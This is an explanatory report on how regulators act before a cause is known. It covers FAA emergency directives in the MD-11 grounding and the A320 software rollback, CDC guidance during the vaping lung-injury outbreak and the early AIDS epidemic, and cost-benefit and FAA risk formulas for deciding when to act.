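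An owner can challenge a directive in court. Judges ask whether the record supports the agency's facts, whether its conclusions are reasonable and how well it explained them. They tend to read the good-cause exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an emissions rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had adopted without prior comment, largely to help one engine maker with a problem of its own making. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the same court declined to defer to the Federal Communications Commission on whether good cause existed. The commission had claimed that a fund was about to run out of money, but the judges found too little evidence.

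Agencies have a stronger legal position when lives are at risk. In *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. FAA* (1995), another federal appeals court upheld flight restrictions that the FAA had imposed without first taking public comment, after a series of air tour accidents. In all three cases, the parties disputed whether there was an emergency, which an agency can prove without knowing the cause.

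An urgent need for one measure doesn't justify skipping consultation on another. Suppose a part needs inspecting this week and replacing with a redesigned one over the next three years. The FAA can order the inspection at once, but it normally has to propose the replacement and take comments first. The draft manual calls adding a long-term requirement to an emergency AD "bootstrapping." The FAA can include the permanent repair only if it is also too urgent for consultation, for instance because the temporary measure isn't safe enough to rely on for long.

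### From receipt to publication

The FAA puts an emergency AD into force by sending a copy to all known owners and operators of the affected US aircraft, by fax, letter or other means, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. Lawyers call this "actual notice." The order binds only those who receive it, and under the draft manual an owner who only hears about it does not have to comply.

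The FAA binds everyone else by publishing the same order in the Federal Register, normally within 30 days. The text must be identical except for small corrections and standard additions such as the cost section. If the two versions differed, owners would have to follow different instructions for the same danger and might wonder whether their own version was good enough.

The FAA published the first MD-11 order on 14 November, six days after sending it out, and gave the public 45 days to comment. The same day, it sent owners a second emergency AD replacing the first. The published version of the second order, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025), appeared on 24 November, took effect on 1 December for anyone who had not already received it, and was open for comment until 8 January 2026. By then MD-11s had been out of service for two months. The FAA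 could still amend the order in response to comments, but commenting could not delay it.

Both orders also contain a paragraph headed "Interim Action," in which the FAA says that it might consider further rulemaking if it later identifies a final remedy. The paragraph sets no expiry date, so the restriction stays in place if the investigation takes a long time or the manufacturer never finds a repair.

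Anyone may also propose another way to deal with the danger, including a change to the deadline, known as an alternative method of compliance. It must provide an acceptable level of safety, and the FAA manager named in the order decides whether to approve it. For the MD-11, the FAA also allowed a Boeing unit that acts on the FAA's behalf to approve some alternative repairs. This saves time but gives part of the decision to employees of the company responsible for the design.

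Owners can often fly an aircraft to a repair base before doing the required work. The MD-11 orders prohibited these flights unless the FAA approved them as an alternative method of compliance. The restriction makes sense when an engine might detach in flight, but it left aircraft stuck wherever they were.

### The MD-11 grounding

UPS had stopped flying its MD-11s on 7 November, the day before the FAA's order. It acted on the advice of Boeing, which merged with the aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. The order still mattered because an airline can end a voluntary grounding whenever it likes. Under the FAA's draft manual, staff should not drop a directive just because the manufacturer says every aircraft already complies.

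Investigators soon had a good idea of what had broken. Airport video showed the engine and pylon coming off, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fractures in the two lugs that connected the back of the pylon to the wing. Both lugs had fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time a part is loaded. Mechanics had lubricated the pylon's bearings 17 days before the crash, and the aircraft was up to date on its visual inspections. A more thorough inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200 cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing), and the aircraft had flown 21,043, so an order to carry out the normal inspections would have been little use.

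The FAA instead required a method that it had approved for inspecting and repairing the aircraft. No such method existed at first, so operators had to wait until somebody developed one.

On 14 November the FAA extended the order to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernized DC-10, because their pylons were similar in design to the MD-11's. This raised the number of US aircraft covered from 109 to 167. A similar design is weaker evidence than an accident involving the same model, but without knowing the cause, the FAA could not tell whether the differences between the pylons mattered. If it had waited to find out, the older aircraft would have kept flying with parts that might have had the same fault.

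Two months later the evidence was much stronger. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, from January 2026, reports fatigue cracking around the entire circumference of the bearing race, a metal ring inside the lugs that had split in two. Boeing had written to operators in 2011 about four similar failures on three other MD-11s, but it had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

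UPS also inspected its own fleet after the crash and found that a pylon bearing had moved out of place on three of its 26 MD-11s, as the radio station Z93 Country (2026) reported from the NTSB's hearing in May. This supports the FAA's second finding, that the condition was likely to exist in other aircraft, although a displaced bearing is not the same as a cracked lug and doesn't mean that an engine was about to detach.

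The FAA also had reason to doubt its own earlier judgment. FAA and Boeing officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had not realized a failed bearing could break the lugs, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), an Associated Press story. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to lengthen an inspection interval from 19,900 cycles to more than 29,000. The accident aircraft would already have been due for inspection under the old interval. It is uncertain whether that inspection would have found the fault, especially as UPS maintained at the hearing that even daily inspections would not have detected a failed bearing. The NTSB's chair cut off that line of questioning as speculative.

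### Back in the air before the final report

The MD-11 was grounded for six months. In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service, as TTNews' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported. The grounding order allowed any aircraft to fly again once its operator had completed the approved work, so the FAA did not need to cancel the order first. FedEx made a test flight on 9 May and resumed commercial flights the next day.

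The approved procedure requires operators to replace the bearings before the aircraft flies again and then every 4,000 cycles, with more inspections in between, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. It therefore does not rely on mechanics spotting a crack. On that schedule, an aircraft with as many cycles as the one that crashed would have had its bearings replaced five times.

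The work was slow. In *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, Kulisch reported for the trade publication FreightWaves that FedEx had 29 MD-11s parked around the world and planned to remove the pylons on site and ship them to Memphis and Indianapolis for new bearings. Pilots also needed refresher training. The first two commercial flights therefore began a gradual return to service.

After the grounding, UPS retired its whole MD-11 fleet and recorded an after-tax charge of $137 million in the last quarter of 2025. FedEx told investors that December to expect the grounding to reduce its operating profit by about $175 million in the winter quarter. Not all of these costs can fairly be blamed on the FAA's order, because UPS had grounded its aircraft before the FAA acted and neither airline could sensibly have flown them without a repair.

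On 24 April 2026 Representative Morgan McGarvey of Kentucky, whose district includes Louisville, urged the FAA to go further and issue an emergency AD that would ground the MD-11 permanently. McGarvey (2026) cited at least ten accidents that had destroyed an MD-11 since 1990 and a higher rate of such losses than for any other wide-body jet still flying in the United States. He also noted that several cargo airlines had already retired the type.

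That record is a serious argument for retiring the aircraft, but it fits poorly with the kind of order McGarvey requested. Part of his case concerns the MD-11's instability on landing, which new bearings will not fix. Regulators have known about that danger for decades, so the FAA would struggle to explain why it suddenly had no time for public comment. Under the FAA's draft manual, long-term requirements such as a permanent ban generally need prior consultation. McGarvey also cited the FAA's power to revoke the approval of an unsafe design, which would suit a permanent ban better. FedEx plans to fly its MD-11s until 2032.

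The NTSB does not appear to have published its final report by early December 2026. In her closing remarks at the May hearing, NTSB chair Homendy said the Board hoped to finish no later than May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). In July the Associated Press expected the report in late 2026 or early 2027. The MD-11 has therefore left and returned to service without a finding of probable cause.

The repair dealt directly with the ring that had failed, and investigators had examined the broken parts by May 2026. It was reasonable to question the repair, though, because Boeing designed it and the FAA approved it, and both had misjudged the same bearing before the crash. The NTSB was still studying why the aircraft failed to climb after losing the engine, and how the 2011 warning had made its way into maintenance manuals. Those answers matter for the final recommendations, but an operator can replace a bearing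 without them. If the final report identifies another weakness in the pylon, the FAA can issue a new directive.

### The A320 software rollback

Three weeks after the first MD-11 order, regulators stopped a far larger fleet because of a software fault, and most of it was ready to fly again within a weekend.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft recovered after briefly losing height, but several people were hurt. The crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took at least 15 people to hospital.

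The pilots' controls in an A320 send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus suspected one of these computers, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), when it was running software version L104. On 28 November the company announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Flight software is supposed to catch such errors, and the worry was that L104 sometimes missed them.

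The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is responsible for the A320's design approval, issued an emergency AD the same day. Under EU rules, EASA must make two findings similar to the FAA's, although the unsafe condition must result from a deficiency in the aircraft or its equipment. EASA described the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident. But it warned that, in the worst case, the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down) could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. After the order took effect at the end of 29 November, operators had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The FAA issued a matching order for US aircraft.

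For most aircraft, the remedy was to restore the previous software version, which took two or three hours. Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320-family jets in service. On 1 December it reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

| | MD-11 | A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to first order | 4 days | 29 days |
| Aircraft affected | 167 in the US, including DC-10s and MD-10s | About 6,000 worldwide |
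| Required before the next flight | Inspection and repair by a method the FAA had yet to approve | For most aircraft, the previous software version |
| Time from first order to return | 6 months for the first aircraft | About 3 days for nearly all |

The rollback was quick mainly because the remedy already existed. Airlines had flown with the earlier software for years and regulators had already approved it, so nobody had to design or test anything new. Airlines could identify the affected aircraft from their records of each one's computer and software. Mechanics could load the old version at the gate or in a hangar without taking the wing apart. EASA also let airlines make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done, whereas the MD-11's operators needed special approval for such flights.

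Identifying the suspect software took much longer than removing it. A320s carried passengers with the L104 software for four weeks after the JetBlue flight while Airbus worked out what might have gone wrong. A grounding order in early November would have ended those flights sooner, but it would have stopped thousands of aircraft after a single incident in which the autopilot kept working. The FAA had a much stronger case for grounding the MD-11 within four days, since the order affected far fewer aircraft and followed a failure that had already destroyed one.

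A rollback also requires more knowledge than a grounding. Grounding an aircraft prevents it from crashing whatever the fault is, but going back to the old software helps only if the fault is in the new software. The regulators did not need to know where the particle came from, though. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar activity had been unremarkable on the day of the JetBlue flight and suggested that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was a more likely cause. The rollback would still work in that case, because the old software was believed to withstand the error whatever the particle's source. But if the fault lay somewhere other than the ELAC, airlines would have changed the software on thousands of aircraft and left the danger in place.

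Some A320s took longer because their older computers could not simply be reloaded. Early press reports said around 1,000 aircraft might need new hardware, but the number later proved lower. Airlines also needed enough mechanics and loading equipment in the right places. The Colombian airline Avianca said the order affected more than 70 per cent of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December.

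Other rollbacks could be much harder. A software update often fixes earlier faults, and removing it brings them back, so a regulator may have to choose between two known dangers. The manufacturer may no longer support the old version, or other systems may depend on the new one, a problem that could also arise with AI models. In any of these cases, engineers would have to write a correction and the regulator would have to approve it before the aircraft could fly. If this had happened with the A320, thousands of aircraft would have been waiting, much like the MD-11, for a remedy that did not yet exist.

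## How does the CDC advise people while an outbreak is still unexplained?

In the summer of 2019, doctors in Illinois and Wisconsin began to see patients, most of them young, with severe lung damage that did not seem to come from an infection. All of them had been vaping. The CDC could not respond as regulators later did with the A320, because nobody knew which of the many liquids and devices was at fault, and the agency has no power to take a product off the market. Instead, in August it began telling people what it knew and suggesting how to protect themselves. It revised the advice several times over the next six months, mostly without knowing the cause.

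### How the CDC sends out advice and who approves it

The CDC sends urgent messages to health departments, laboratories and clinicians through its Health Alert Network (HAN). Many recipients pass them on, and they reach more than a million people, according to the CDC's *Health Alert Network (HAN)*. In April 2021, the CDC used the network to tell doctors about the pause in the use of one COVID-19 vaccine.

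The CDC grades each message by urgency. According to its *HAN Message Types* (2014), a Health Alert calls for immediate action, a Health Advisory contains recommendations that may be able to wait, and a Health Update rarely needs a quick response. The grade can affect how quickly a message is forwarded. Utah's target is one hour for an alert, 24 hours for an advisory, and three business days for an update, according to Utah DHHS's *Health Alert Network*.

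Longer guidance appears in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR), the CDC's journal. If the next issue is too far off, the editors post an article online as an "early release." Clinical guidance often has "interim" in its title.

Scientific guidance must pass an internal review called clearance. Under a policy that the CDC (2005) updated in May 2020, authors submit a draft to the center or office they work for, and its associate director for science approves it. More sensitive or prominent documents need approval from higher up. If the draft covers another center's subject, that center has ten business days to comment. After that, the authors' center may proceed without its comments, so a slow reviewer can't hold up a warning indefinitely. Clearance should take 30 days or less, and each center must have a faster procedure for emergencies. The MMWR requires clearance even for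 reports by authors outside the agency.

During the vaping outbreak the CDC worked much faster, publishing its August and October guidance three days after the date of the latest case count and its December guidance ten days after.

The advice is not binding, because states hold most of the legal power over public health and doctors decide how to treat their own patients. Even the case reports the CDC relied on were voluntary (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020, *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak*). The CDC has federal quarantine powers over certain infectious diseases, but these do not apply to a harmful liquid. A state can go further, as Massachusetts did in September 2019 when it temporarily banned the sale of all vaping products.

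In return, the CDC can move quickly, since it does not need to show good cause for skipping public comment, as the FAA does.

### August and September 2019: a warning about vaping in general

The CDC later named the illness EVALI, short for "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury." THC is tetrahydrocannabinol, the compound in cannabis that produces the high. The CDC's advice to the public changed as follows.

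| Data as of | Cases and deaths | Evidence on the cause | Advice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2019 | 215 possible cases, 1 death | All patients had vaped; no product in common | Consider not vaping if you are concerned |
| 8 October 2019 | 1,299 cases, 26 deaths | Most patients had used THC products | Do not vape THC; consider not vaping nicotine |
| 13 November 2019 | 2,172 cases, 42 deaths | Vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from all 29 patients tested | Do not vape THC; consider not vaping at all |
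| 10 December 2019 | 2,409 hospital cases, 52 deaths | Vitamin E acetate in 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people | Do not vape THC; consider not vaping at all |
| 14 January 2020 | 2,668 hospital cases, 60 deaths | Vitamin E acetate strongly linked; other chemicals not ruled out | Do not vape THC; general warning dropped |

The totals are not strictly comparable, because in December the CDC stopped counting patients who had survived without a hospital stay.

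The CDC issued its first full set of recommendations on 30 August in *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Using E-Cigarette Products* (2019), a Health Advisory, which is the middle grade of notice. Doctors had found no infection in many of the patients, and antibiotics alone had not reliably helped. Many patients had vaped THC, but investigators could not consistently link the illness to any one substance or product.

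The advisory had separate recommendations for clinicians, health officials and the public. The CDC asked clinicians to report any severe, unexplained lung disease in a patient who had vaped in the previous 90 days. It also asked them to find out what the patient had used, where it came from, which device and brand it was, whether anyone else had shared it, and whether any liquid remained for testing. The CDC asked health officials to search the records of poison centers and medical examiners for cases that doctors had missed. Much of this guidance served the investigation as well as the patients, since the CDC needed the answers to find the cause.

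The CDC suggested only that members of the public who were worried "consider refraining" from e-cigarettes while the investigation continued. It more firmly advised everyone against buying vaping products off the street or adding anything to them, because it considered these practices unwise whatever the investigation found.

A week later, Schier, Meiman and colleagues (2019), in *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*, published the first guidance marked "interim." They suspected that a chemical was the cause, because every patient had vaped and there was no consistent evidence of infection. They now advised everyone, not just people who were worried, to consider not vaping. They still used the case count from 27 August.

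They also set out a case definition so that every state would count the same illness. A case was "confirmed" if the patient had vaped in the 90 days before symptoms, had abnormal lung images, tested negative for infection and had no other plausible diagnosis. It was "probable" if the patient had an infection, or had not had the minimum tests, but the doctors did not think infection fully explained the illness. The definition was deliberately broad, which reduced the risk of missing cases, but some of the patients counted probably had a different illness.

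### October: firm about THC, cautious about nicotine

By October the CDC had information on what 573 patients had vaped. Of these, 76 per cent reported THC products and 58 per cent reported nicotine products, with many using both. Siegel, Jatlaoui and colleagues (2019), in *Interim Guidance for Health Care Providers Evaluating and Caring for Patients*, therefore told people not to vape THC at all, although the CDC had not yet identified any particular chemical as the cause.

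However, 13 per cent of these patients said they had used only nicotine. If they were right, a warning about THC alone would not have covered the product that injured them. The CDC therefore continued to recommend that people consider refraining from nicotine products too. It added that adults who vaped to quit smoking should not go back to cigarettes. This was necessary because a warning against vaping could lead people to smoke, which is known to kill.

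Most of the October document was about treatment. On 2 October the CDC had asked nine lung and intensive-care specialists, chosen by professional medical societies, for their individual views. It combined their views with patient records and published case reports. The CDC advised doctors to take a chest X-ray of patients with suspected EVALI and admit anyone whose blood oxygen was below 95 per cent or who was struggling to breathe.

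The evidence on corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, was weaker. Of 140 patients who received them, 82 per cent improved, but there was no comparison group and some might have recovered anyway. The drugs can also worsen certain infections. Siegel and colleagues stated both problems and left the decision to the doctor, preferably with advice from a lung specialist.

### What the lung fluid showed

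Laboratories first looked for the cause in leftover vaping liquids. This was slow because patients had often used several products, any of which might have been harmless. The CDC then turned to fluid from the patients' lungs, which doctors collect by washing saline into part of the lung and drawing it out again. They had already done this for some patients as part of their care.

On 8 November, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) reported on samples from 29 patients in ten states in *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak*. All 29 contained vitamin E acetate, an oily substance that sellers were using to thicken or dilute illicit THC liquids. It is common and generally harmless in skin creams and vitamin supplements, but few researchers had studied the effects of inhaling it. The team found none of the other oils and additives it had tested for.

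The samples also helped with the puzzle of the nicotine-only patients. Three patients who denied using THC had traces of it in their lungs.

This study had no healthy comparison group, so vitamin E acetate might also have been present in many vapers who were well. It included only patients whose doctors had taken and kept fluid. Blount and colleagues called for comparisons with healthy volunteers and for animal experiments before anyone concluded that the additive caused the illness. In the meantime, they recommended that nobody add it to vaping products.

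The second study, *Vitamin E Acetate in Bronchoalveolar-Lavage Fluid Associated with EVALI*, followed on 20 December. Blount and colleagues tested 51 patients from 16 states and 99 healthy people from an existing study of smoking. They found vitamin E acetate in 48 of the patients and none of the healthy group. The three patients without it all had "probable" rather than confirmed EVALI, and each had another diagnosis that could explain the lung damage. Nine of the 11 patients who denied vaping THC had THC or its breakdown products in their lungs.

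The contrast is striking, but the comparison group was not ideal. It consisted of 52 people who neither smoked nor vaped, 29 cigarette smokers and 18 people who vaped only nicotine. Researchers had collected 90 of the 99 samples before 2019, and vitamin E acetate appears to have reached the illicit market only in late 2018 or early 2019, so most of the healthy group would have had little chance to inhale it. A better comparison would have been people who vaped THC in 2019 and stayed well.

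Other evidence made up for some of this. In Minnesota, none of ten vaping products that police seized in 2018 contained vitamin E acetate, but all 20 THC products seized in September 2019 did. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no vitamin E acetate in 197 nicotine products that patients had used. The additive could also plausibly cause injury by interfering with the natural coating that keeps the lungs' air sacs working. Blount and colleagues considered whether it might only be a marker for another poison, but they could not find one that occurred alongside vitamin E acetate, was in use across the country and had arrived or sharply increased in 2019.

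### November and December: revising the treatment advice

The clinical guidance changed for other reasons too. Influenza was spreading by November, and its symptoms can look much like those of EVALI. In *Interim Guidance for Health Care Providers for Managing Patients*, Jatlaoui, Wiltz and colleagues (2019) urged doctors to test for flu and to be careful about giving corticosteroids to outpatients. Nearly all the evidence for the drugs came from hospital patients, and outpatients were more likely to have an ordinary infection that the drugs could worsen. The CDC had again consulted the nine specialists.

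In October and November, the CDC recommended a follow-up visit within one to two weeks of leaving the hospital. It then examined 1,139 patients who had gone home by the end of October. Thirty-one returned to the hospital, typically four days after discharge, and seven died, typically after three days. An appointment a week after discharge would have been too late for most of the patients who died. The December update, *Interim Guidance for Health Care Professionals Evaluating and Caring for Patients* (Evans, Twentyman and colleagues, 2019), therefore recommended a visit within 48 hours of discharge, and stable vital signs for at least a day before patients went home. Patients who returned or died were more likely to have chronic illnesses such as heart disease or diabetes.

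The original interval was a reasonable guess, since nobody yet knew how patients did after discharge. But doctors could not tell from the October guidance that the interval was based on less evidence than the advice around it.

### January and February 2020: dropping the general warning

The CDC's advice to the public narrowed more slowly than the evidence about the cause. On the day the agency announced the second lung-fluid study, its *New Cases in Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use-Associated Lung Injury* (2019) still suggested that people consider refraining from all vaping, because there might be more than one cause.

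A broad warning can obscure a more important one. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued on 16 January 2020 that the CDC still was not describing THC products precisely enough, the Washington Examiner reported. He feared that young people using these products might not realize the warnings applied to them.

The CDC removed its warning to avoid all e-cigarettes from its website that week, according to 6abc's *CDC no longer recommending people avoid all e-cigarettes, focuses on THC-containing products* (2020). It kept its recommendations against vaping THC, especially from informal sources, and against adding vitamin E acetate to any vaping product.

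The stated uncertainty had barely changed by January, when Krishnasamy and colleagues wrote that the evidence was still insufficient to rule out other chemicals, including some in products without THC. About 14 per cent of patients still reported using only nicotine. They might have been right, but they might also have been mistaken or untruthful about what they used, or had another illness. In December the CDC had treated a possible second cause as a reason to warn people against all vaping, but in January it no longer did. It had therefore changed its judgment of how much weight to give that possibility, at a time when cases were falling and the link to vitamin E acetate had grown stronger.

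The CDC last updated its main outbreak page on 25 February 2020, listing 2,807 hospital cases or deaths, including 68 deaths. In *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020), it described vitamin E acetate as "strongly linked" to the outbreak. It made a stronger claim when it explained that it had stopped collecting case reports partly because investigators had identified the "primary cause." The CDC also advised adults who vaped nicotine in place of smoking to give up cigarettes completely, but did not tell them to stop vaping.

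It is hard to say how many injuries the advice prevented. Hospital admissions peaked in the week of 15 September, almost four weeks before the October guidance against vaping THC. Krishnasamy and colleagues listed the August warnings, news coverage, police seizures and sellers' decisions to stop using the additive as possible reasons for the later decline, but could not separate their effects.

### AIDS in 1983: knowing how a disease spreads

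The CDC had given advice on an unexplained disease long before EVALI. On 4 March 1983 the MMWR published recommendations from the US Public Health Service, of which the CDC is part, on preventing AIDS. By then doctors had reported more than 1,200 cases and 450 deaths, but nobody had established the cause. French researchers first described the virus now called HIV that May, and a year later American researchers published strong evidence that it caused AIDS.

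Investigators could still work out how the disease spread by looking at who had caught it. The pattern resembled that of hepatitis B, which spreads through sex and blood. Cases had appeared among people who injected drugs and people with hemophilia, who depended on clotting products made from donated blood. Patients' friends and coworkers were not falling ill, which suggested that the disease did not spread through casual contact.

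This was enough for officials to choose some sensible precautions without knowing the cause, as with the closure of the helicopter route in Washington. They recommended that people avoid sex with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS, that members of high-risk groups not donate blood or plasma, and that doctors give transfusions only when patients medically needed them.

Without a test, officials could not tell which donors were infected, so they had to ask whole groups not to donate, including Haitian immigrants, most of whom were at little risk. The CDC dropped Haitians from its list of high-risk groups in 1985.

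Officials said the donor restriction would last only until laboratory tests were available. A blood test arrived in March 1985, but the FDA kept a lifetime ban on donation by men who had sex with men until 2015. Some caution was reasonable at first because early tests could miss recent infections. But an interim measure can easily outlast its justification if nobody has to review it.

### Writing advice that will have to change

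The best of the EVALI guidance kept facts, suspicions and open questions separate. In October, Siegel and colleagues wrote that THC products appeared to play a role, that no particular chemical had emerged as the cause, and that they could not rule out nicotine products. A doctor could see from this why the CDC was firm about THC and tentative about nicotine. Readers are also less likely to feel misled by a revision if they knew from the start which parts were uncertain. Health officials have drawn the same lesson from food-poisoning warnings that named the wrong food.

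The CDC also varied the strength of its wording, mostly reserving "do not use" for advice with better support and using "consider refraining" for the rest. The softer phrase was awkward in November, when Jatlaoui and colleagues wrote that the only way to be sure of avoiding the risk was "to consider refraining" from all vaping products, because considering it would not protect anyone.

The CDC also gave both the publication date and the date of the case count, so readers could tell that the September guidance still used August's figures. In December, Evans and colleagues stated the old follow-up interval beside the new one and gave the data behind the change, so a doctor could find the one revised instruction without comparing two long documents.

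The CDC also separated temporary advice from permanent advice. It introduced some recommendations, such as that young people should never vape, with the words "regardless of the ongoing investigation." These would still apply even if the main suspicion turned out to be wrong.

The CDC was less good at explaining in advance what would change its advice. It repeatedly promised to update its guidance as new data arrived, but that promise was too general for readers to check. In November, it could have said that it would drop the nicotine warning if further tests of nicotine products found no vitamin E acetate and lung fluid continued to show THC in patients who denied using it. The January change would then have been easier to understand, and critics could have asked sooner why it had not happened. The 1983 donor recommendation did name such a condition, though officials did not keep to it.

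### Can the CDC still do this in 2026?

The channels still work, but the government can easily interrupt them. In January 2025 the new administration paused most outside communication by federal health agencies, and the MMWR missed two weekly issues. In October the government sent layoff notices to the journal's staff and withdrew them the next day. The White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. CIDRAP's *New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work* names Erica Schwartz as the agency's new head.

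The CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026), a Health Advisory issued on 4 December during a continuing outbreak, gives guidance on preventing, identifying and reporting cases. The country had recorded nearly 7,000 cases in 2026, the most in 35 years, and had recently lost its official status as a place where measles no longer spreads continuously, according to Contagion Live's *CDC Issues Measles Health Advisory* (2026). In August, the agency had warned in *Risk of Severe Arboviral Disease* (2026) that patients taking drugs that suppress or alter certain immune cells risk severe disease from viruses such as those that mosquitoes carry.

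The CDC's messages have become less frequent. It issued about 15 a year between the vaping advisory of August 2019 (number 421) and the measles advisory (number 534), but the measles advisory was only the second in the nearly four months after the later August warning. This may not be a sign of reduced capacity, because the COVID-19 pandemic raised the earlier average and four months is a short period.

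Neither of the 2026 advisories shows how well the CDC would handle another EVALI. Doctors have known the cause of measles for decades, and the agency can draw on established advice about vaccination and isolation. Maintaining a working mailing list would be only a small part of responding to an unexplained illness, which would again require staff to collect case reports from dozens of states, develop new laboratory tests and revise the guidance every few weeks.

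## How much evidence is enough to act early?

The evidence needed to justify an interim measure depends on the expense and disruption it would cause, how well it would work and what could happen before investigators know more. Evidence that justifies a warning may be far too weak to justify stopping a fleet.

### Comparing action with delay

One way to decide is to act now if:

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the hazard is real, and H is the harm a real hazard would be expected to cause before better evidence arrives. s is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure over the same period, including side effects. Harm and cost have to be in the same unit, so somebody has to put a value on injuries and deaths.

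Rearranging the formula gives a break-even probability, C ÷ (H × s). If the hazard is more likely than that, acting is better than waiting.

The numbers in this example are invented. A city bus loses its brakes on a hill, and investigators see a 20 per cent chance that the cause is a faulty valve design used across the fleet. If so, they expect crashes to do $100,000 of harm a day on average. A laboratory will report on the valve in 30 days, so H is $3 million. Daily brake checks by mechanics would prevent 80 per cent of the harm. They would cost $200,000 to set up and $4,000 a day to run, or $320,000 in all. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $3 million × 0.8 = $480,000, so the operator should start the checks.

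| Invented case | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Break-even probability | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checks, as above | $480,000 | $320,000 | 13% | Yes |
| Laboratory reports in 10 days | $160,000 | $240,000 | 30% | No |
| Laboratory reports in 90 days | $1,440,000 | $560,000 | 8% | Yes |
| Probability is 10%, not 20% | $240,000 | $320,000 | 13% | No |
| Set-up cost doubles | $480,000 | $520,000 | 22% | No |
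| Park every bus, at $50,000 a day | $600,000 | $1,500,000 | 50% | No |
| Drivers test brakes before each trip ($30,000 in all, prevents 30% of harm) | $180,000 | $30,000 | 3% | Yes |

A longer wait for the laboratory's result strengthens the case for daily checks because their set-up cost is the same however long they last. Parking the buses has no set-up cost, and its cost and benefit both grow in proportion to the wait, so the break-even probability stays at 50 per cent whether the laboratory takes a week or a year.

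The formula compares one measure with doing nothing. If several measures pass, the operator should choose the one with the largest surplus. At 20 per cent the mechanics' checks narrowly beat the drivers' tests, but at 10 per cent only the drivers' tests are worth their cost.

### Reversible measures and the value of one more test

A cheap measure needs less evidence because less is lost if the hazard turns out not to exist. The same is true of a reversible measure. If a laboratory clears a suspect valve, for example, the operator can stop the extra checks and lose only what it has already spent. An irreversible measure commits the operator to the full cost from the start, so it may be better to wait for more evidence.

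Suppose replacing every valve would cost $4 million and, if the valve is faulty, prevent $30 million of harm over the life of the fleet. With a 20 per cent chance that it is faulty, the expected benefit is $6 million, so replacement is better than doing nothing. If another test could settle the question in five days, the operator should wait for the result and have drivers test their brakes in the meantime. Waiting would add $100,000 of expected harm (0.2 × 5 days × $100,000 a day), but it would give an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a needless $4 million replacement, which is worth $3.2 million.

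A test is not worth waiting for if no likely result would change the decision. The drivers' tests make sense at any probability above 3 per cent, so there is no reason to delay them for a result that could at most lower the probability from 20 to 5 per cent. Similarly, the NTSB had no reason to wait for its night flights after the Washington collision, because no result from them could have made 75 feet of separation safe.

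Some measures are harder to reverse than they look, like the 1983 restriction on blood donors, which long outlasted its original purpose. A false alarm can also make people slower to believe the next warning.

### How the FAA calculates risk

FAA engineers use a formal method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), to estimate how many people a known fault is likely to kill. The formulas below come from a draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, written to replace a 2011 edition. The agency released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for parts makers.

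For a fault that is equally likely at any age of the aircraft, the expected number of deaths across the fleet is:

Fleet risk = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs per flight hour |
| U | Hours each aircraft flies per day |
| Σ | Number of aircraft |
| T | Number of days |
| CP | Probability that the fault leads to a given accident |
| FIR | Deaths in such accidents, as a share of the people aboard |
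| EO | Number of people aboard |

The first four inputs give the number of times the fault will occur, and the last three convert that into a number of deaths. If a fault has never occurred, engineers can set F at 0.693 divided by the hours flown so far, which is the rate at which there would have been an even chance of seeing no failures. For parts that wear out, such as the MD-11's cracked lugs, engineers instead forecast how many aircraft will develop the defect and multiply that number by the chance that nobody notices it in time.

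Individual risk, the chance that one person aboard dies in an hour of flight, is F × CP × FIR. The FAA needs both individual risk and fleet risk, because a fault in a few aircraft could put everyone who flew on them in serious danger even if the fleet risk was low.

| What engineers calculate | Guideline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody acts, over the fleet's remaining life | 3 deaths | Helps decide whether there is a safety issue |
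| Individual risk if nobody acts | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Helps decide whether there is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the fix is in place | 3 deaths, or 1 when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Most the FAA should accept |
| Individual risk until the fix is in place | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Consider urgent action and minimize passenger flights |
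| Individual risk until the fix is in place | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | No passenger flights for any period |

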